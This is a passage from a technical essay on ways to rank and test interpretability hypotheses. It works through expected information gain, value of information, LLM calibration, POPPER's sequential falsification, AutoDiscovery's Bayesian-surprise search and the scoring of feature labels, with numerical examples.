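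| 0.05 | 90% | 10% | 32% | 0.6% | 0.12 |

The first two rows differ only in the test, so a hypothesis's expected gain needs to be rescored whenever the test changes. It might be worth finding a better test for the feature label, such as texts that fit the label but not its rivals.

The same good test yields less than a quarter as much information on the long shot as on the even-odds claim. This is partly because most long shots fail, as everyone expected, and partly because a positive result would increase entropy. It would raise belief in the refusal head from 5% to 32%, which most researchers would find exciting, but it would also leave them less certain than before, with entropy rising from 0.29 to 0.91 bits. The average gain is positive only because a negative result is much more likely and nearly settles the question.

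Expected gain is also low for obvious claims, which some novelty measures score highly. The hypothesis about Icelandic knitting patterns scored 100 for relative neighbour density, but if researchers are already 97% sure that it is true, the expected gain from the good test is only 0.07 bits.

However, the formula has no term for a question's importance, so a question about knitting patterns gets the same score as one about refusals if their three probabilities match.

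### Adding importance and cost

Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, notes that researchers usually choose an experiment by maximising a measure of information with costs set aside. To turn expected gain into a measure of promise, one can multiply it by the value V of the answer and divide by the cost C of the test:

promise score = V × gain / C

Suppose the refusal hypothesis would save 200 hours of later work if true, and a feature label with even odds of being true would save five. Each has a good test that takes an hour. The refusal hypothesis scores 200 × 0.115 / 1 = 23 and the label scores 5 × 0.53 / 1 = 2.7, so the refusal hypothesis now ranks first even though it is less likely to be true.

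These scores are useful for ranking, but they don't measure hours saved. To estimate that, a researcher has to work out how the result would change what people do. Suppose that building on the refusal hypothesis would waste 20 hours if it were false. Without a test, the expected return is 0.05 × 200 − 0.95 × 20 = −9 hours, so nobody should build on it. With the test, researchers would build on it only after a positive result, for an expected return of 0.045 × 200 − 0.095 × 20 = 7.1 hours. The test is therefore worth 7.1 hours, and it takes one hour to run.

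If a wrong feature label would waste one hour, using the label untested returns 2 hours on average, and using it only after a positive result returns 2.2. The test takes an hour and adds only 0.2 hours to the return, so it isn't worth running, even though it yields over four times as many bits as the refusal test.

This calculation gives the value of information, which is how much a result can improve a decision. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes expected information gain as a special case. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) states that the two are equal when the payoff is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the truth. That payoff suits a researcher who only wants accurate beliefs. Estimating the hours is better for someone whose plans depend on the answer, though the estimates may be rough.

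### Probabilities from a language model

The simplest way to get the three probabilities is to ask a language model for them. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works for interpretability experiments, but there is evidence from nearby fields.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had language models propose changes to programs that train prediction models. Five models then predicted how each of 269 changes would affect the program's score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It predicted the right direction for 82% of the changes, and the squared correlation (R²) between its predictions and the outcomes was 0.49. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did worst, with 69% and 0.13.

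All five models underestimated large effects, and even Opus 5.5 predicted changes averaging about 0.61 times their actual size. If the same were true of ablations, a model would predict a drop of about 0.32 for L4.H1, whose removal cut accuracy on belief questions by 0.52. That is barely above Mechanist's threshold of 0.30, so the model might put the probability of a positive result only slightly above 50%. But Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas, which is reassuring when one model both writes the hypotheses and supplies the probabilities.

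*ArchitectureIQ* (2026) tested similar predictions about training neural networks. Models did far better than chance, but they often kept the same preference when a change of dataset should have reversed it. This error especially affects estimates of expected gain, which depends on how the prediction changes when the hypothesis is false.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gave models biological hypotheses such as "drug D downregulates gene G in cell line C", along with up to 16 results from related experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked a true hypothesis above a false one about 75% of the time. But their stated probabilities tended to be too low and were no more accurate overall than answering 0.5 every time. The models also overreacted to new evidence. In the worst case, an untrained open model's log-odds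 shifted about eight times as much as the outcomes justified.

Poor calibration can reverse a ranking by expected gain even when the model has the hypotheses in the right order of probability. Suppose two hypotheses have the same good test, and a model understates the odds of both by a factor of four:

| Hypothesis | Actual probability | Correct gain | Stated probability | Computed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
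| A | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.53 |

The model correctly gives B a higher probability than A, but the test of B now appears more informative, even though the test of A should come first. This happens because the gain peaks near even odds, so lowering every probability moves some hypotheses towards the peak and others away from it. Fitting a correction to past predictions and outcomes can fix such errors. Igoe and colleagues found that this worked nearly as well as retraining the model, but it requires a record of tested hypotheses, which a new interpretability project won't have.

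### Choosing experiments by expected gain

Igoe and colleagues also trained an open model, Ibis0, to estimate probabilities better and used it to choose experiments. For each candidate experiment, Ibis0 estimates the chance of a positive result. A second model writes one plausible positive result and one plausible negative one, and Ibis0 estimates the probability of the main hypothesis given each. The expected gain is calculated from the average entropy of those two estimates, weighted by the chance of each result. This takes five model calls per candidate.

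The system chose among 16 experiments for each hypothesis. The first experiment chosen this way reduced entropy by 0.155 bits on average, compared with 0.131 bits when the imagined results were drawn from past data instead. Asking a model directly which experiment to run gave at most 0.062 bits, and random choice gave 0.023. Ibis0 did no better than other models when asked directly, so good calibration helped only when the system also computed the gain.

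Those figures may overstate the advantage. Igoe and colleagues measured every method's gain with one of their own trained models, which could favour choices made by a closely related model. When the methods were instead compared by the probability given to the correct answer, computing the gain did only slightly better than asking Opus 5 directly. Half of the hypotheses were also true by design, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when most hypotheses are unlikely to be true.

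In Murphy's system, a language model proposes equations that might describe a chemical reaction or a simulated neuron, and ordinary statistical inference, rather than the language model, assigns them probabilities based on the data. The system then approximates expected information gain by choosing experiments for which the surviving equations predict different results. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) similarly computes the gain from explicit models, counting information about both which family of equations is right and what its parameters are.

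Some interpretability hypotheses could be written as short programs that predict where an attention head will attend on any prompt. Two hypotheses, such as "attends to the recipient's name" and "attends to the second name", may make the same prediction for some sentences and different predictions for others. A computer could search thousands of sentences for those where their predictions differ most.

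### HypoAgents: updating beliefs from papers

HypoAgents uses Bayesian updating and entropy to decide which hypotheses to rewrite. Duan, Tian and colleagues tested it on 100 machine-learning questions from ICLR 2025 papers (*Bayes-Entropy Collaborative Driven Agents for Research Hypotheses Generation and Optimization*, 2025).

For each question, a language model writes several hypotheses and scores their novelty, relevance and feasibility. The system combines each hypothesis's three scores into one, scales the combined scores to add up to 1, and uses them as prior probabilities. It then retrieves passages from published papers and has the model estimate how likely each passage would be if a given hypothesis were true. The system updates the probabilities, rewrites the hypotheses whose individual entropy is above a threshold, and repeats the cycle.

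With five hypotheses per question and 12 cycles, the average Elo rating from a language-model judge rose from 98.5 points below the real paper's abstract to 17.8 points above it. The entropy of the pool fell by 0.92 bits.

These results show that the judge came to prefer the rewritten text. Nobody ran an experiment on any of the hypotheses. The comparisons also varied only the number of cycles, the pool size and the entropy threshold, so they can't show whether choosing hypotheses by entropy works better than choosing them at random.

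The probabilities also don't estimate how likely each hypothesis is to be true. A more novel hypothesis gets a higher prior, although novelty is no reason to think a claim is true. The priors must also add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others, even though several hypotheses could be true at once.

Falling entropy is weak evidence of learning here, because the system can count the same papers again in every cycle. Suppose five hypotheses start with equal probabilities, and the model gives the passages for one of them a likelihood of 0.6 and the passages for each of the others 0.5. If the hypotheses and passages stay the same, 12 updates raise the probability of the first hypothesis from 20% to 69% and lower the entropy by 0.81 bits, even though the last 11 updates use no new evidence.

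### POPPER: testing with a limit on false positives

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system designed to run several tests of a hypothesis and accumulate evidence across them while limiting false positives. One agent proposes an observation that should hold if the hypothesis is true and is unlikely otherwise. A checker rejects proposals that have little bearing on the hypothesis, and a second agent writes and runs the analysis.

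Each analysis produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. POPPER converts it into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

The system multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10. When there is no effect, the chance of the product ever reaching 10 is at most 10%, so the system can stop after any test without exceeding that error rate. This guarantee holds only if the p-values are valid and the tests are relevant.

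In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. The first test gave a p-value of 1.0, which lowered the evidence from 1 to 0.5. The second gave a p-value of 0.0088, which raised it to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the fourth gave 0.00047, which raised the evidence to 30.8, well past the threshold.

Huang and colleagues created false hypotheses by shuffling columns of the data to destroy any real relationship. On three sets of hypotheses from biology and other fields, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of the false ones and 58% to 64% of the true ones. Without the relevance checker, it accepted 13% to 34% of the false ones. Nine computational biologists working on one of the sets had similar error rates but took almost ten times as long.

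Shuffled data are easy negatives because they contain no misleading correlations. In interpretability, a false hypothesis often has some support. For example, zeroing a head might lower accuracy on belief questions only because the head helps the model read names. The experiment validated POPPER's error control on data with nothing to find, so POPPER may make more errors when a plausible rival explanation exists.

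Another version of POPPER asked a language model how many times more likely each result would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Expected gain depends on this same comparison between a and b. With a target of 10% false acceptances, this version produced 15%, 2% and 18% on the three sets, so its errors weren't consistently in one direction.

Measured error rates like POPPER's can replace guesses at a and b, though POPPER itself doesn't compute expected gain. On the set covering several fields, it accepted 64% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones. At those rates, a verdict on a hypothesis with even odds has an expected gain of 0.24 bits, less than half that of the good test in the first case.

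### When to skip the score and run the test

One objection to these estimates is that many interpretability tests take seconds, so researchers could run them all and skip the scores. Pythia-1B, for example, has only 128 attention heads, and a single graphics processor can easily zero each one in turn on a few hundred prompts.

Whether scoring pays depends on its cost relative to testing and on how well it separates good hypotheses from bad ones. Let π be the share of the pool that is worthwhile, and suppose a score passes a fraction g of the worthwhile hypotheses and a fraction f of the others. Finding one worthwhile hypothesis without scoring costs an average of 1/π tests. Scoring lowers the cost per find if:

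cost of a score < (1 − π)(g − f) × cost of a test

If 10% of the hypotheses in a pool are worthwhile, and a filter passes 60% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, the filter is worth using only if it costs less per hypothesis than 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 36% of the cost of a test. A filter that passed good and bad hypotheses equally often would not be worth using at any cost.

Suppose a score takes five model calls at 2 cents each, or 10 cents. Scoring is then worthwhile only if the test costs at least 28 cents. An ablation that takes 20 seconds on a processor renting for $3 an hour costs less than 2 cents, so running it is better than scoring it. Mechanist's full procedure, with about forty ablations per claim, would cost 67 cents, so scoring would be worthwhile.

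This comparison assumes that more hypotheses are always available. If researchers need every good hypothesis in a pool of 200, they must also test the 152 that the filter rejected. Those tests would find the other eight good ones, an average of 19 tests for each.

Testing a hypothesis also takes more than processor time. One script can ablate every head, but a hypothesis with its own prediction may need its own code. Khan and colleagues' agent writes a plan and a program for each validation and can try up to five times to run the code. Those model calls could easily cost more than scoring the hypothesis.

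Testing every hypothesis also produces more false positives than filtering first. If the pool contains 20 true hypotheses and 180 false ones, a test with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false-positive rate returns 18 correct positives and 18 wrong ones. Applied to the 48 hypotheses that pass the filter, it returns about 11 correct positives and 4 wrong ones, assuming the filter and the test make unrelated errors. Running more controls on every positive would also reduce false positives, but it would make the tests slower.

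Even quick ablations become impractical when a hypothesis involves several components. Pythia-1B has 341,376 possible sets of three heads, and testing them all at 20 seconds each would take one processor 79 days. Wang and colleagues first ranked the heads by Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions are to particular parameters, and then ablated heads near the top. A score computed from the model being studied can therefore narrow the search before a language model or a person rates any hypotheses.

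Other tests each take a lot of compute. To learn when the belief heads form, Wang and colleagues had to repeat their measurements on versions of Pythia-1B saved throughout its training. In another case study, Mechanist tested whether a model can pick up unsafe behaviour from another model's safe-looking answers. That required fine-tuning a teacher model, generating and filtering its answers, and fine-tuning students on them, with three training runs for each result. Five model calls take far less compute than that, so even a weak score could be worth having.

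For such experiments, running part of the test before committing to the rest can also help. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) notes that research agents usually train every run to the end, whereas a person watches the early results and stops a run that looks hopeless. It has models forecast the remainder of a training run from the first 20%. Someone studying when a head forms could measure it at three saved versions of the model, update the probabilities, and recompute the expected gain before measuring the others.

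## Measuring how far a result moved belief

Expected information gain depends on guesses about results that nobody has seen yet. After a test has finished, researchers can measure how far its result moved an observer's beliefs, a quantity called Bayesian surprise. AutoDiscovery uses this measure to decide which hypothesis about a dataset to test next, with a language model as the observer.

### Surprise as a change in belief

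Itti and Baldi (2005), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start with an observer who gives a probability P(M) to each of several models M of the world. New data D changes these probabilities to P(M|D). The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones:

surprise = Σ P(M|D) log [P(M|D) / P(M)]

If the data leave every probability unchanged, the surprise is zero.

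For the long-shot hypothesis about a refusal head, a positive result would raise belief from 5% to 32%, a surprise of 0.53 bits, while a negative result would produce a surprise of only 0.05 bits. The test's expected gain is the average of these two values weighted by their probabilities, 14% and 86%, or about 0.12 bits. The positive result is more surprising even though it increases entropy, because surprise measures how far belief moves, not how certain it becomes.

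An improbable result can have zero surprise in this sense. Suppose zeroing head L4.H1 makes Pythia-1B answer in Portuguese, and the chance of this was one in a thousand whether or not the head copies cities. The result doesn't change belief in the copying hypothesis, so it isn't surprising. A researcher would still want to know where the Portuguese came from, but neither hypothesis explains it. Surprise therefore depends on which explanations the observer was considering.

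How far a result moves belief also depends on what the observer has already seen. A television screen full of static shows a new and extremely improbable pattern in every frame. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls this the "snow-screen paradox". The first frames may change a viewer's beliefs about what is on, but later ones barely change them.

Itti and Baldi tested their measure on eye movements. Eight people watched video clips, and 72% of their gaze shifts went to places that were more surprising than average. When four viewers looked at the same place, the figure was 84%. The researchers computed surprise from simple image features such as colour and motion, and it predicted gaze better than five other measures. This is good evidence that surprise attracts attention, but it doesn't show that surprising things are worth knowing.

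### Counting answers before and after a test

To apply the formula to a language model, Agarwal and colleagues needed a number for the model's belief. They get one by asking the model repeatedly whether a hypothesis is true:

1. Ask n times before the test, and let k₁ be the number of "true" answers.
2. Represent the earlier belief as Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁).
3. Run the test, ask n more times with the result in the prompt, and let k₂ be the new number of "true" answers.
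4. Represent the later belief as Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂).
5. Compute the divergence between the two, but set the score to zero unless the mean has crossed 0.5.

A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1, in this case the probability that the data support the hypothesis. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b), and it becomes narrower as a and b grow.

Suppose n is 10 and the model answers "true" eight times before the test. The earlier belief is Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75. The table shows what happens after three possible results, with the divergence in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

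| "True" answers after the test | Later belief | Mean | Divergence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | Beta(10, 12) | 0.455 | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| 2 of 10 | Beta(11, 11) | 0.500 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 3 of 10 | Beta(12, 10) | 0.545 | 1.28 | 0 |

In the bottom row, seven of the model's ten answers are "false" after it is given the result. The score is still zero because the later belief pools these answers with the ten earlier ones, and 11 of the 20 are "true".

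The general rule follows from the mean of the later belief, which is (1 + k₁ + k₂)/(2 + 2n). This is 0.5 or less when k₁ + k₂ ≤ n, or equivalently:

k₂ ≤ n − k₁

The right-hand side is the number of "false" answers before the test. If the model leaned towards "true", the result counts as a surprise only if there are no more "true" answers afterwards than there were "false" answers before. For example, if the model answered "true" ten times out of ten before the test, it must answer "false" all ten times afterwards for the result to count. If the model leaned towards "false", the inequality is reversed.

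If a model's answers split five to five before the test, the mean starts at exactly 0.5, and any change counts as a surprise. Six "true" answers afterwards give a divergence of only 0.13 nats. But AutoDiscovery's search gives every surprise a reward of 1 whatever its size, so this small change gets the same reward as the fall from eight "true" answers to one.

### The choices behind the number

Agarwal and colleagues pool the answers a language model gives before and after it sees new evidence, because they found that the evidence can completely override its earlier belief. GPT-4o started with a belief of 0.96 that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51. Pooling these with the earlier answers gave 0.74, which preserves some of the original belief. This example covers only one hypothesis. A drawback of pooling is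 that it gives n old answers the same weight as n new ones, whether the experiment used ten prompts or ten thousand.

A later version of AutoDiscovery lets researchers change that weight. If the new answers count double, the bottom row of the table becomes Beta(15, 17), with a mean of 0.469, and the same answers count as a surprise.

The divergence also depends on the number of answers. With 30 answers each time instead of 10, and 24 "true" before and 3 after (the same shares as in the top row), it rises from 2.43 to about 7.6 nats. The opinions haven't changed, but more answers make both distributions narrower. The original experiments used 30 answers with GPT-4o and 8 with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, so surprises in nats aren't comparable between the two models.

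In February 2026, the team revised the method to address several of these problems. The model now chooses among five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because with two options a model that leans only moderately towards a claim may choose "true" almost every time. The model can also decline to comment. The method now uses the change in the mean instead of the divergence, and the search reward grows with the size of that change.

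### Steering a search

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree. To extend the tree, the system selects a hypothesis it has already tested and gives the language model all the experiments and results on the path back to the root. The model proposes another experiment and a hypothesis that predicts its outcome. The system then writes and runs the code, asks for beliefs before and after the result, and adds the reward to the record of every hypothesis on the path.

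To choose where to extend the tree, the system scores each branch:

score = surprises in the branch / visits to the branch + C √(2 ln(visits to the parent) / visits to the branch)

The fraction favours branches whose visits have often produced surprises, and the second term, scaled by C, favours branches that the search has rarely visited. Suppose C is 1 and a parent has 20 visits. Branch A has produced 7 surprises in 14 visits, and branch B has produced 1 in 5. A scores 0.50 + 0.65 = 1.15 and B scores 0.20 + 1.09 = 1.29, so the search visits B next. If C were 0, it would choose A.

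Surprise can be measured only after a hypothesis is tested, so the score can't rank untested hypotheses. Researchers who have 200 interpretability hypotheses and can test only 20 couldn't use it to choose where to start. They could use it only to choose later tests based on earlier results, on the assumption that follow-ups to surprising results are likely to be surprising too. For example, they could group related hypotheses, test one or two from each group, and use the remaining tests on the groups that produced surprises.

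This approach needs many tests. AutoDiscovery took an average of 75 seconds per hypothesis, so testing 500 hypotheses one at a time would take about ten hours. That would be feasible if each test were a single ablation, but if each required fine-tuning several models, the budget would probably run out before the branches had useful records.

When a script can run every test quickly, researchers can rank the results by surprise. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with a program that runs standard statistical analyses on up to a million subsets of a dataset in under ten minutes. They used a language model only to put the findings into words and to supply the beliefs against which surprise was measured. The program produced an average of 109 surprises after duplicates were removed, though most of its analyses were simple, such as correlations. An interpretability group could similarly zero each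 attention head in a small model, then read the most surprising results first.

### Surprising the model and surprising people

Agarwal and colleagues compared their search, AutoDiscovery, with four others on 21 datasets, testing 500 hypotheses per run with GPT-4o. One generated every hypothesis independently, and another followed a single chain. The other two also searched a tree, either by always extending the best branch or by keeping the best eight hypotheses at each level. AutoDiscovery found 5% to 29% more surprises than these methods and did best on 17 of the datasets. But with o4-mini, it did no better than always extending the best branch, possibly because o4-mini proposed fewer duplicates.

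The comparison used the same measure that the search was trying to maximise, with the same model as observer. It therefore shows that the search finds results that score well on that measure, but not whether those results are valuable. Most of the surprises were hypotheses that the model had believed but the data failed to support, so a typical discovery is the absence of a plausible relationship. This makes sense, because the model writes each hypothesis as a prediction of what the experiment will find.

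To find out whether people would be surprised too, the team recruited annotators with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field. Three annotators rated each of 1,620 hypotheses across four datasets. The hypotheses came from four versions of the search, one that used Bayesian surprise as its reward and three that asked the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. Human ratings below run from 0 to 1.

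| Reward used in the search | Human surprise | Human interest | Human utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked about surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked about interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked about utility | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The difference in human surprise is far too large to be chance, since the 95% interval around 0.67 runs from 0.63 to 0.71. It is less clear what "surprise" means here, because the questionnaire the paper describes asked annotators how strongly they believed each hypothesis but didn't show them any results. It presumably means that their belief disagreed with the result, so the 0.67 may show mainly that people and GPT-4o make similar wrong guesses. The overall figure is also higher than those for annotators with low, medium and high familiarity with the subject (0.64, 0.66 and 0.62), so it can't be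 an ordinary average of the three groups.

Bayesian surprise may have had another advantage. The paper's example of a direct question, "is this hypothesis interesting to you?", is about the hypothesis, not its result. If the other rewards ignored results, that would help explain why they were worse at finding surprising ones.

The last two columns of the table matter more for promise. Searching for surprise produced hypotheses that people found no more interesting or useful than the others. Even asking the model about utility didn't raise the utility ratings. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and utility are too vague to guide a search. The ratings partly support that, but the small differences could have other causes. All four searches explored the same datasets with the same language model, so their hypotheses may have been about equally useful. The annotators also spent a median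 of 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses, and were asked whether knowing the truth *could* be useful, which is nearly always the case.

The study gives no evidence that surprise identifies important hypotheses. Like expected information gain, surprise doesn't account for how important an answer is or how much work it takes to get. Learning that a head thought to track commas tracks semicolons could move belief as far as learning that a head thought to be harmless switches off refusals. A research group that wants the second kind of result has to assess importance separately.

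### Surprise and citations

Agarwal and colleagues justify their choice of reward partly with evidence that surprising research has more impact. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, studied about 20 million biomedical papers, half a million physics papers and 6.5 million patents. They treated a paper's subject keywords as its "content" and the journals it cited as its "context". They then trained a model on each year's publications to predict which combinations would appear the next year. The less probable a paper's combination, the more surprising they considered it.

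They then checked how often surprising papers were hits, meaning among the 10% most cited of their year. Biomedical papers with the most surprising contexts were about four times as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising contents were twice as likely. Papers that were highly surprising in both were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were hits. The most surprising patents were only twice as likely to be hits.

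Unlike AutoDiscovery's Bayesian surprise, this kind of surprise measures how improbable a combination of topics is. Calculating it doesn't require an experiment, so in principle it could rank untested hypotheses, which Bayesian surprise can't do.

But every paper in the study had already passed peer review, and that selection could produce much of the link with impact. Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary ideas, of which 100 are good, and 1,000 odd ones, of which 20 are good. Reviewers accept every good idea, half of the weak ordinary ones and 1% of the weak odd ones. Among the published papers, two thirds of the odd ones are good (20 of about 30), compared with 18% of the ordinary ones (100 of 550). Oddness then looks like a sign of quality, although odd ideas in the original pool were only one fifth as likely to be good. Shi and Evans expect the link with impact to depend on how sceptical reviewers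 are of novel work.

Machine-written hypotheses have not passed through such a filter. The hypothesis about Icelandic knitting patterns would be a very improbable combination of keywords, but it would still not be worth testing. Keywords are also too coarse to separate most claims about components. For example, "L4.H1 tracks beliefs" and "L4.H1 copies cities" could easily come from papers with identical keywords and citations.

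Citations are an imperfect measure of worth, partly because they vary between fields, as *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* notes. Nobel-winning papers in Shi and Evans's data had highly surprising contents but less surprising contexts than average, so citations and Nobel prizes, two common signs of success, are associated with different kinds of surprise.

### When earlier results explain later ones

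AutoDiscovery's original method may keep rewarding minor variations on one discovery, because it asks for the observer's prior belief without mentioning what the search has already found. For example, after the search finds that zeroing L4.H1 harms answers about James's beliefs, the method can still count the same result for Maria's beliefs as surprising, even though a person who knew the first result would expect the second.

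Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured how often this happens. Before each test, they showed the observer the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses with their results, then asked for its belief. They counted a surprise when the average belief moved by at least 0.3. In runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets, the original method found an average of 85 surprises, and the new one found about 53.

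That 37% drop is a net figure. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, but new ones appeared, equal to 16% of the original total. In the new cases, the earlier results had pushed the observer's belief away from what the next test would show. More evidence usually helps an observer predict results, but related findings can also mislead it.

Experts in neuroscience and social science gave some support for the correction. They judged that earlier findings largely implied 13 of 44 surprises in one field and 8 of 32 in the other. With so few cases, the true shares could be from about 15% to 45%. The paper doesn't yet include details of the study.

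The obvious remedy is to reward the search only for surprises that remain after the observer has seen the earlier results. When the researchers tried this, it made almost no difference to the number of such surprises. A reward arrives only after the budget for a test has gone, and the search was still picking at random among the follow-ups it had written. They therefore changed how it picks:

- It drops a hypothesis if seeing the earlier results moves the observer's belief in it by more than 0.2, since those results probably already give the answer.
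- Among the rest, it prefers the hypothesis least similar to those already tested.
- It removes duplicates during the search instead of at the end.

Suppose the observer gives a 50% chance that zeroing L4.H1 harms answers about beliefs in sports questions, then raises it to 85% after seeing the result for cities. The shift of 0.35 is above the limit, so the search would skip testing the hypothesis. Unlike the surprise score, this rule can be applied before the test. It can't identify the most promising hypotheses in an interpretability pool, but it could remove redundant ones as results come in.

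With all three changes and 500 hypotheses per run, the search found 30.62% more surprises, or about 41 extra per run. Removing duplicates during an ordinary search gave about half of that gain. Part of the rest may come from how the study measured success, because the filter and the final count used the same model and showed it earlier results in the same way. The filter can also reject a hypothesis that is worth retesting. If the first result about L4.H1 came from a bug, a filter that treats that result as correct would discard the follow-ups that might expose the error.

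### Whether the search is curious

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) question whether systems like these explore in any deep sense. They argue that because a language model's weights stay fixed while it works, most agents only sample in different ways from the same distribution. They would use "curious" only for a system that predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions from what it observes, chooses actions in order to learn from them, and keeps what it has learned.

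They treat AutoDiscovery as one of the systems that come closest. Its choice of experiment depends on what the experiment is expected to reveal, and nobody gives it a research question. But people still choose the datasets, and the results stay in the search tree instead of updating a model.

A reinforcement-learning agent rewarded for failing to predict what it sees can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because random noise never becomes predictable. Itti and Baldi's observer avoids this by learning that the screen is random, which an observer whose earlier beliefs never change can't do. If an interpretability agent measured each ablation on only ten prompts, small effects would appear and disappear by chance, and each reversal could count as a new discovery.

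Putting earlier results in the prompt is a partial answer. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can improve a model's predictions, and propose tests of whether a system really learns. For interpretability, one could have the observer predict the effects of zeroing 20 heads, show it the results for 50 others, and then have it predict the effects for the same 20 again. If its predictions improve more than those of a copy that saw no results, the observer has learned something about the model. Otherwise, later surprises show only that it still doesn't understand the model.

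### A language model as observer of another model

None of the experiments on AutoDiscovery or its follow-up examined the internals of neural networks. Applying the method to them would change the observer's relevant knowledge and how far anyone can trust the results.

The observer may already know the answer for well-studied components from its training. A recent model may answer "true" every time when asked whether head 9.9 of GPT-2 small copies the recipient's name, so a test that confirms it will produce no surprise. The score can therefore screen out known results without a literature search. It can also flag published claims that fail, such as a head whose accepted name turns out to be wrong. But a result published after the observer's training would still look like a discovery. Agarwal and colleagues suggest including the literature in the calculation, which would help with this problem.

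Most heads have not been studied in the literature, so when asked whether zeroing head L7.H3 of Pythia-1B harms answers about beliefs, the observer has little evidence except that zeroing most heads changes little. If it answers "false" ten times out of ten for every head, the crossing rule counts a result only when all ten later answers are "true". The score then picks out the heads with unmistakable effects, which anyone could find by sorting the ablation results by size.

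If the observer instead splits five to five on every head, almost any clear result will count as a surprise, whether or not the head matters. Letting the observer decline to comment separates ignorance from evenly balanced evidence, but it also makes results score higher where the observer is ignorant. Suppose the observer declines eight times out of ten and splits its other two answers. Ten firm "true" answers after the test move its mean belief from 0.50 to 0.86. If it had split all ten of its original answers evenly, the same result would have moved the mean only to 0.73. A search that rewards large changes will therefore tend towards components that the observer has no information about. This is useful for mapping a new model, but those components aren't necessarily important.

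Faulty experiments are a more serious problem, because wrong results are often surprising. Suppose an observer believes 100 hypotheses, 95 of which are true, and 5% of experiments give the wrong verdict. On average, correct experiments will refute 4.75 of the five false hypotheses, and faulty experiments will refute 4.75 of the 95 true ones, so half of the surprising results will be errors.

When Agarwal and colleagues checked 175 of AutoDiscovery's experiments on one dataset, they judged 98% of the implementations faithful to the plan. They didn't report a separate figure for the surprising results, where errors should be more common. Experiments on model internals also seem more likely to go wrong. Khan and colleagues' agent often wrote code that crashed, which is easy to notice, but a script that fails to attach the ablation to the head runs normally and reports no change in accuracy.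 That result would appear to refute a hypothesis that everyone expected to hold, and the search would then run more of its experiments on that branch. Rerunning each surprising test with newly written code before adding its reward to the tree would catch many such errors. Because surprises are a minority of the results, this would take much less computation than repeating every test.

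## Deciding whether a tested hypothesis held up

Researchers can check a proxy score only against the verdicts on hypotheses they have tested, and some of those verdicts are wrong. If a bug in the ablation script makes the test of a true hypothesis come out negative, researchers will wrongly count it as an error when a score ranks that hypothesis first. How often this happens depends partly on the type of hypothesis. Researchers usually judge feature labels by how well they predict activations, and roles by comparing them with published accounts. For larger claims, they may have to rerun the experiments.

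### Scoring feature labels

In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 and scored each label by simulation. Given the label, a language model predicts how strongly the neuron will activate at each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Simulation takes a lot of computing, so researchers usually ran it on a few texts, many of which activated the neuron strongly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced methods for learned features that need less. In detection, a model reads the label and several short texts, then predicts which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, each text has some words marked, and the model predicts whether those words are the ones that activate the feature.

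These methods can give different results for the same label. Suppose a feature is active on "bank" only in texts about rivers, and its label is "the word 'bank'". The label would probably do well in fuzzing, where the model mainly has to recognise the marked word, but it would fail in detection on texts about money that contain the word.

To compare the methods with human judgement, the researchers had people rate how well 81 labels described texts that activated the features. The costs below are for scoring 100,000 features. Every method uses Llama 70B as the scoring model except the one in the last row, which uses only embeddings of the label and the texts.

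| Method | Cost | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding similarity | about $50 | 0.32 |

With 81 labels, the differences among the top three could be due to chance. But the methods that need less compute did about as well as simulation, which makes it practical to score labels for a whole model.

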